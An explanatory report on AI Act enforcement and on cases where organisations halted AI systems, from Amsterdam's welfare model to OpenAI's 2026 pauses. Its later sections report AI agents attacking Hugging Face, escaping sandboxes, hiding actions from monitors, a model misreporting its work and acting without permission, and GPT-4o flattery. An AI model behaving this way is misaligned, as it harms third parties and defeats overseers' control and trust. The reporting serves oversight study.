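| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Possibly a preference for private discussions |
| High-risk requirements and Article 20 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing, because no duty exists to enforce |

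Authorities' powers took effect before the duties they enforce. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79* and *Article 82* both give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, while *Article 20* gives 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses. An authority could open an evaluation of hiring software today, but it could not find a breach of Article 9. It could not easily use Article 82 instead, because that article covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them do not apply yet either.

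The postponement could also leave a lasting gap. Read literally, the exemption for systems released before the high-risk rules apply frees them from Article 82 as well as Article 9. If the emergency-software company sold its first copy to a private call centre in November 2027, an authority might need another law to remove the software after a child's death.

Many countries were also slow to appoint authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that in March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had a listed single point of contact, the authority that represents a country in dealings under the Act. As of 17 June, nine countries had designated both the authorities that police AI systems and those that oversee notified bodies, 12 had made partial progress, and six had appointed none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Member states were still organising their enforcement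 in September, according to *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026).

The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports, by contrast, that every country complied and notified the Commission of its authorities. The figures may measure different things, since a government can list existing data protection and financial regulators before its parliament has given them new powers. A list of 2,000 names is therefore weak evidence that any listed authority has the staff to test emergency-call software.

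Some countries are further ahead. Denmark, Italy and Finland have passed laws that name their authorities, and Spain created a dedicated AI agency before the EU adopted the AI Act. Even in these countries, an authority with a legal mandate may not be able to carry out a difficult technical evaluation.

Authorities may also have acted without any public announcement. For example, a provider might voluntarily withdraw a system after a phone call from an official. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, so the record of penalties should eventually be better than the record of such withdrawals.

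### Halts ordered under other laws

Authorities have already used data protection, consumer and communications law to halt AI systems. These cases show that a government can make a company stop, though not how the AI Act will work.

| Case | Trigger | Time taken | Order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy, 2023 | A companion chatbot gave unsuitable replies to children and did not check users' ages | Weeks after press reports | Stop processing Italian users' data | The data protection authority fined the developer €5 million in 2025 and found its age checks still deficient |
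| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | A data leak, no clear legal basis for training on personal data, and no age checks | 10 days after the leak | Stop processing Italian users' data | OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored the service after four weeks with new privacy information and age checks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The Chinese developer gave inadequate answers about its use of personal data | Two days after the authority announced its questions | Stop processing Italian users' data | The app left Italian app stores, but people could still download the model |
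| Everalbum, US, 2021 | A photo app misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | About four years after the feature began | Delete the photos and the models built with them | The company accepted the order; the app had already closed |
| Rite Aid, US, 2023 | Facial recognition wrongly flagged pharmacy customers as shoplifters | More than three years after the company stopped using it | No facial recognition for security for five years; delete the images and related models | The chain closed its last stores in 2025 |
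| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | Users made sexualised images of women and children without consent | About two weeks after the images began to spread widely | Block access to Grok | Both countries restored access within a month, after assurances about safeguards |

The fast orders had a narrow legal basis. Italy's data protection authority could temporarily ban ChatGPT before finishing its investigation, and it needed only serious doubts about how OpenAI handled personal data. It did not have to show that ChatGPT's overall residual risk was unacceptable. The employer in the hiring example could face the same kind of order today, since the software processes applicants' personal data.

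An order made on this basis requires a fix for the legal problem, which may not be the most dangerous one. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI changed its privacy information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. None of these changes would make a false medical answer less likely. A data protection order against the emergency software could likewise end with a better privacy notice while the software still placed sick children too low in the queue.

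The Replika case is closer to an example of a failed measure. Two years after its original order, the authority found that the developer's age checks still did not work properly. It fined the company, but children could have used the service in the meantime.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took much longer than the Italian authority, and in both of its cases the product or practice had ended before the order came. But its orders were more thorough than a suspension, after which a company can restart its service. Deleting a model prevents the company from later profiting from data it should not have used. In 2022, the FTC obtained a similar order against the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

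The Rite Aid order also required the company to discontinue any other automated biometric system it later used to identify or track customers if it could not control the risks to them. This is almost exactly the rule missing from Article 9. But it bound one company that had already caused harm, and only because that company had agreed to a settlement.

The Grok cases show how much the choice of procedure affects speed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service first and negotiated afterwards. The same month, the United Kingdom's communications regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X, the platform that includes Grok. An investigation can produce a better-founded decision, but the service can usually continue in the meantime. X restricted the image tool within days of the first block, so pressure from several governments probably had some effect before any investigation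 finished.

In the EU, the AI Office could now handle such a case under the AI Act itself, because X is a very large platform and the ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without adequate safeguards has applied since 2 December.

None of these authorities first established that the developer had no measures left to try. The cases are good evidence that states can enforce a halt, especially against a service that runs on a company's own servers, but weaker evidence that an authority would permanently ban a useful system because its residual risk was too high.

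### From an internal finding to an order

An authority can order a halt only if it learns about the danger. At the hiring company, the decisive evidence is a test report showing a gap of three percentage points between disabled and other applicants. The report could reach an authority in several ways, but each can fail.

The most direct power of market surveillance authorities is to demand technical documentation. They can also inspect premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer software. For high-risk systems, they can obtain the source code if documents and tests are not enough. A national equality body can now get the documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider for it if necessary. But an authority with 1,000 products to watch will ask about this system only if something has drawn its attention, and a report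 that describes the gap as acceptable may not look alarming.

Incident reports draw attention, but usually after somebody has been harmed. They work better for the emergency software than for the hiring software, because a death is hard to overlook. After the harm has happened, the provider's internal warning is useful mainly as evidence of what the company knew.

A data scientist could warn an authority before the hiring software went on sale. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, including breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. She would still have to judge whether she had seen a breach. If management had raised the limit and recorded a reason, the change might be legal, and she might decide that reporting it was not worth the risk to her career.

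Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. A company that builds products on someone else's general-purpose model can also complain to the European Commission about the model's provider, through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Such a company may notice faults that ordinary users miss. Rejected job applicants are much less able to notice faults, since they see neither the test results nor the other applicants.

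When a company abandons a system before release because its risk is unacceptable, the AI Act does not generally require it to report that assessment. Article 20 covers only systems already on the market or in service, and data protection law requires consultation only if the controller still wants to go ahead. Abandoning the system protects the public from that product, but a competitor could spend two years building hiring software with the same fault, and an authority reviewing it would not know that another company had already tried every obvious fix.

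If companies had to report every abandoned project, they would worry about revealing trade secrets, and engineers might avoid writing down bad results. A narrower rule could require a short confidential notice when a company finds a severe risk that it cannot reduce, without penalizing the company for finding it. Authorities would learn which problems recur, with little disadvantage to honest companies.

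Staff shortages weaken every route. EU law already requires member states to give market surveillance authorities enough money and qualified people, yet many countries missed the deadline for appointing authorities under the AI Act. Under the amendment, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the actual amount depends on the EU's budget. The AI Office can recover the full cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but it first needs the staff to investigate.

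Even a well-staffed authority cannot fully recall a model that people have downloaded. A provider that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies on thousands of private computers. The Italian order against DeepSeek had this limit, since removing the app did not remove the openly available model. For such models, a decision to stop is fully effective only before the developer publishes the weights, when the developer may be the only one who knows that the risk is too high.

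## Whether organisations stop

Authorities often learn of a danger late or never, so the decision to stop usually falls to the organisation that built the system. Several organisations have voluntarily halted an AI system, but few were in the position of the hiring company, which has run out of measures and still has an unacceptable risk.

A halt would be a true case of this kind if it met three conditions:

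1. an assessment found a serious risk;
2. the organisation tried to reduce the risk, and its measures fell short;
3. the organisation stopped for that reason, and not mainly because of cost, poor performance, bad publicity or a legal threat.

The length of the halt also matters. A company that stops for two weeks while its engineers fix a fault has found a measure, so its halt was only a delay.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

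The closest match is Smart Check, a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. According to an article in the newspaper *Trouw*, available in English from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and the city wanted to avoid a repeat. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the fullest technical account. Lighthouse spent eight months testing the model, partly through analyses that the city ran on its own data.

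Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 data points, none of which directly stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in a rejected application. It also wanted the system to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform caseworkers.

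To test for bias, the city first had to choose a measure of it. The original model produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
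| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the last measure and against everyone else on the other three. A city looking for an excuse to keep using the model could have picked the last measure. Amsterdam chose to compare the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because needless investigations harm applicants.

In a first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often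 than Dutch ones. Overall, the model treated vulnerable groups worse than the caseworkers did.

The city then tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which came from past investigations. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

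Part of this problem has no technical solution, because retraining cannot make an imperfect model fair on every measure at once when groups differ in how often they need investigating. Suppose the model wrongly flags 15% of the applicants in each group, which would satisfy the city's definition of fairness. If it flags 50% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones in total, then 30% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants are wrong (15/50), compared with 43% of those on Dutch applicants (15/35).

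From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The Dutch government's algorithm register stated that the city would decide after this pilot whether the new way of working was better for its residents. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

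Amsterdam's assessment had shown a serious risk, and the city stopped its welfare AI project soon after a measure failed in live use. The halt appears to have lasted, since Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, treated the project as a failure a year and a half later.

The city's reason for stopping is less clear, because the model also performed poorly. The city found the system neither fair nor effective, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy of the *MIT Technology Review* investigation. Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the score that triggered an investigation, but it found the reversed bias harder to explain. The city would have faced a harder choice if the model had saved officials a great deal of work while treating women unfairly, and nobody knows whether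 it would still have stopped.

Amsterdam stopped because a serious attempt had failed at a point where it had already planned to decide whether to continue. It could still have raised the threshold or reweighted the data again for gender. Stopping on that basis was sensible, because engineers can always propose another round of training. It was easier for Amsterdam than for a company, because the caseworkers could take the work back.

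### Amazon's hiring tool

An older case at Amazon looks much like the hiring company's. The journalist Jeffrey Dastin reported in October 2018 that Amazon had abandoned software for rating job applicants (*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). His account relied on five people familiar with the project.

Amazon's engineers began building a tool in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers made it neutral to these terms but could not be sure it would ignore other signs of gender. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

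The residual risk here was unknown, rather than measured and found too large. A cautious assessor would treat the two cases almost the same, since a company that cannot tell whether its software discriminates cannot honestly call the risk acceptable. But the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random, so Amazon had a good commercial reason to drop it. One of Dastin's sources said that a new team would try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

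The public learned about the project more than a year after it ended, and only because insiders talked to a reporter.

### OpenAI's pauses

The most prominent halts so far are OpenAI's in 2026. They began after the company's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. The attack became public in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that month that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed the point at which its own policy required it to halt development.

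On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to the attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Meanwhile, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to gather evidence that the model would behave as intended.

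OpenAI resumed the other training because it believed it had found adequate measures. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If those investigators report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Some of the monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and Fortune (2026) points out that such reasoning does not always reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

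The pause turned out to be a delay. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks, and it responded with stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of safety report that accompanies a new model, is dated 3 September, 16 days after the pause was announced.

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed this could not happen. It stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It announced the pause on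 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

This halt ended on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the halt, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the fixes are good enough. Earlier in the year, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

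Part of the September halt was permanent. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that OpenAI decided never to restart the training run in which the agent escaped. The run's rewards had already penalised such behaviour. The company would begin a new run with more measures to keep the model to its task. This is arguably a case of stopping a system because no measure made its risk acceptable, but on a very small scale, and a training run is much easier to replace than a product.

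### The unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI came closer to a real stop on 28 September, when it confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports the company's reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

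OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than its earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Poor performance therefore cannot explain the decision, though it might explain those in Amsterdam and at Amazon. OpenAI's decision is the best evidence so far that a company will hold back a capable system because of its risks.

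The public does not know what OpenAI tried before giving up. Jain's account establishes that the model failed the tests, but not that engineers retrained it and failed again. Zeff reports that the company shifted its effort to the safety of later, more capable models, so it may have had a fix and thought it quicker to move on. OpenAI abandoned one version of the model for good, but customers waited only weeks for a better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November. A company that scrapped version 6.1 of its hiring software and sold version 6.2 two months later would probably call that a postponed launch.

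### Anthropic's limited release

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not halt it. In April 2026 the company decided not to offer the model to the general public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

This does not meet the conditions, because Anthropic supplied the model to customers. The restriction was the measure, and the company evidently judged the remaining risk acceptable for a small group of users. Axios reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI now give some models to selected partners first, and that neither company is stopping.

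Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. By late September, 北京商报 reports, it had frozen the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments, suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. This followed cases where its models broke out of test environments and reached real systems. The slowdown was partial and a repair was under way, so it resembles OpenAI's pauses more than Amsterdam's decision.

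### Releases despite warnings

Organisations have also gone ahead after someone inside raised doubts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI published an account of the mistake the following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so the company launched it. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

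The testers felt uneasy but had not found an unacceptable risk, and OpenAI had no test for this particular fault. The episode shows how measurements can outweigh a warning based only on an impression. The product team's measurements favoured launching, but they partly reflected how much people enjoy flattery. OpenAI concluded that it should block a launch over such behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that.

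Google received a more formal warning before it launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the next month that reviewers had submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready and could cause harm, and that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled it. She replied that she had passed on a list of risks to senior managers, who had made the decision together, and that Google had launched Bard as a limited experiment. Despite the serious risk found in the assessment, Google relabelled the release and went ahead, and Bard stayed on the market.

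### How the cases compare

| Case | Serious risk found | Measures tried and insufficient | Stopped for that reason | Did the halt last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Largely, but the model also performed poorly | Apparently |
| Amazon's hiring tool, by 2017 | Yes | Probably; the engineers could not rule out further bias | Partly; its ratings were also unreliable | The tool did not return, but a new team planned another attempt |
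| OpenAI's two-week pause, 2026 | Yes | The old controls failed; OpenAI then added new ones | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Yes | One control failed; OpenAI then repaired it | Yes | No, except for one training run |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | Not public | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes for this version; a successor followed in November |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes | No; restricted access was the measure | No full halt | Not applicable |
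| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Only informal doubts before release | A quick change to its instructions came before the rollback | Stopped only after release | Yes for this version |
| Bard, 2023 | Yes, by the reviewers | Not public | Did not stop | Not applicable |

Only Smart Check comes close to meeting all three conditions with a lasting halt, though poor performance gave the city a second reason to stop. The motives in the frontier cases are clearer, but a measure or a replacement soon followed.

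### Separating risk from other reasons

One way to judge whether an organisation stopped because of the risk is to ask whether it would have continued with the same risk if everything else had gone well. Amsterdam and Amazon might have, because they also had tools that barely worked as a reason to stop. OpenAI probably would not have continued with GPT-6.1 Astra, though it had concerns besides the model's behaviour. Its agents had been in the news all summer, and it could have faced lawsuits if it released a model it knew to be deceptive and something went wrong.

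Legal exposure is especially hard to separate from risk as a motive for stopping a system, because the law attaches liability to the same harm. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing growing concerns about the technology in society. Earlier that year, a judge had approved the company's $650 million settlement over the same feature. Its parent company, Meta, began testing facial recognition again in 2024 to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces. Facebook may have been sincere about the risks in 2021, but the settlement alone would have given it enough reason to shut the system down.

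*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) looked for common patterns in accounts of 40 cases in which an organisation stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. Abandonment typically went through six phases: someone discovered a problem, the problem was diagnosed, news of it spread, critics and the organisation argued over it, the organisation made a decision, and the system came to an end. In this pattern, outside pressure usually comes before the decision. A case like the hiring company's, in which engineers find the gap themselves and tell only their managers, would seldom appear in such a sample because researchers would be unlikely to learn of it.

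*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. Several reasons often applied to the same system, so the number of cancelled systems is little guide to how often a failed risk assessment was enough on its own to stop one.

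Companies often abandon AI projects for ordinary reasons. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in North America and Europe, S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry (2024) interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for RAND about why AI projects fail, and identified five root causes, including misunderstood goals, inadequate data and problems too difficult for the technology. Unacceptable risk to other people was not one of the five. But the interviews were about failure, and a team that stops a dangerous product may not consider that a failure.

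### Why nobody knows how often organisations stop

The rate of stopping would be a simple fraction:

rate = systems halted because no measure was enough ÷ all systems for which no measure was enough

Neither number is available. Most early abandonments stay private, since a company has no duty to announce a product it never launched. Amazon's project became known through anonymous sources. Lighthouse learned the details of Smart Check through a public records request. Amsterdam answered it at once, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken the journalists more than a year. The best-documented case therefore comes from an unusually open organisation, and others may behave differently.

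The number of failed assessments is just as hard to establish, partly because many organisations do not assess their systems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Because neither had run such a test, both would be missing from the fraction even if their models were worse than Amsterdam's.

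The public record can mislead about how often organisations stop AI systems, because the apparent rate depends mostly on how many risky releases journalists expose. Suppose that 100 systems have a risk that no measure makes acceptable. Their developers quietly abandon 40, publicly halt three and release the other 57, so the true rate of stopping is 43%. If journalists expose two of the releases, the public knows of three halts and two releases, and the rate looks like 60%. If they expose 12, it looks like 20%.

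Publicising a halt may also help a company's reputation, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests to customers and investors that it is powerful. CPO Magazine remarked that so many AI developers disclosed similar incidents after the Hugging Face attack that "it almost seemed like a marketing campaign", though it added that independent testing had since confirmed the models' tendency to misbehave. A company can benefit from the publicity even when the safety problem is real. If companies announce the halts that flatter them and hide the embarrassing ones, the known cases are not representative of all halts.

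Even with complete records, someone would have to decide what counts as one system. Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra is a permanent halt if each version is a separate system, but a short delay if the whole Astra series is one product. A company that develops a new version every month could report several halts a year without ever withdrawing from a market.

### Pressures for and against stopping

Sunk cost is the most familiar pressure to continue. Money already spent on a system is gone whether or not the company releases it, so in theory it should not affect the decision, but a manager who cancels a project has to explain where the money went. Amsterdam had invested heavily in Smart Check and stopped anyway, but the city did not need to earn the money back from customers.

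Companies face more pressure from revenue and rivals, and the argument that a careless competitor will take over if they stop is strongest for those building the most advanced systems. Safety also has running costs, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market, according to The Next Web, which gives them a reason to show growth. Governments can press companies to continue or to slow down. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. Yet *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June his administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of another model over security concerns.

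Liability is probably the strongest pressure to stop, because it makes a company pay for harm to other people. Reuters reports that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of these organisations might sue or take their business elsewhere. But liability works only if the victims know what happened. Agents that break into a website leave traces, but a disabled applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects will probably never find out about the error.

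Staff can stop a release because they see the test results before anyone else does. OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Their influence depends on whether managers listen, and the GPT-4o testers had less success. Customers are a weaker check before release because they have not seen the product, but they can act quickly afterwards. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, partly because customers complained about its flattery.

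These pressures favour stopping when it costs the company little money. OpenAI's September pause affected only internal work, and ChatGPT stayed available to paying customers. When the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had the predecessor to sell and a successor in development. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The worry is greater for a small company with a single product. The hiring company has nothing else to sell if it stops, and the people deciding whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable may lose their jobs if they decide that it is not.
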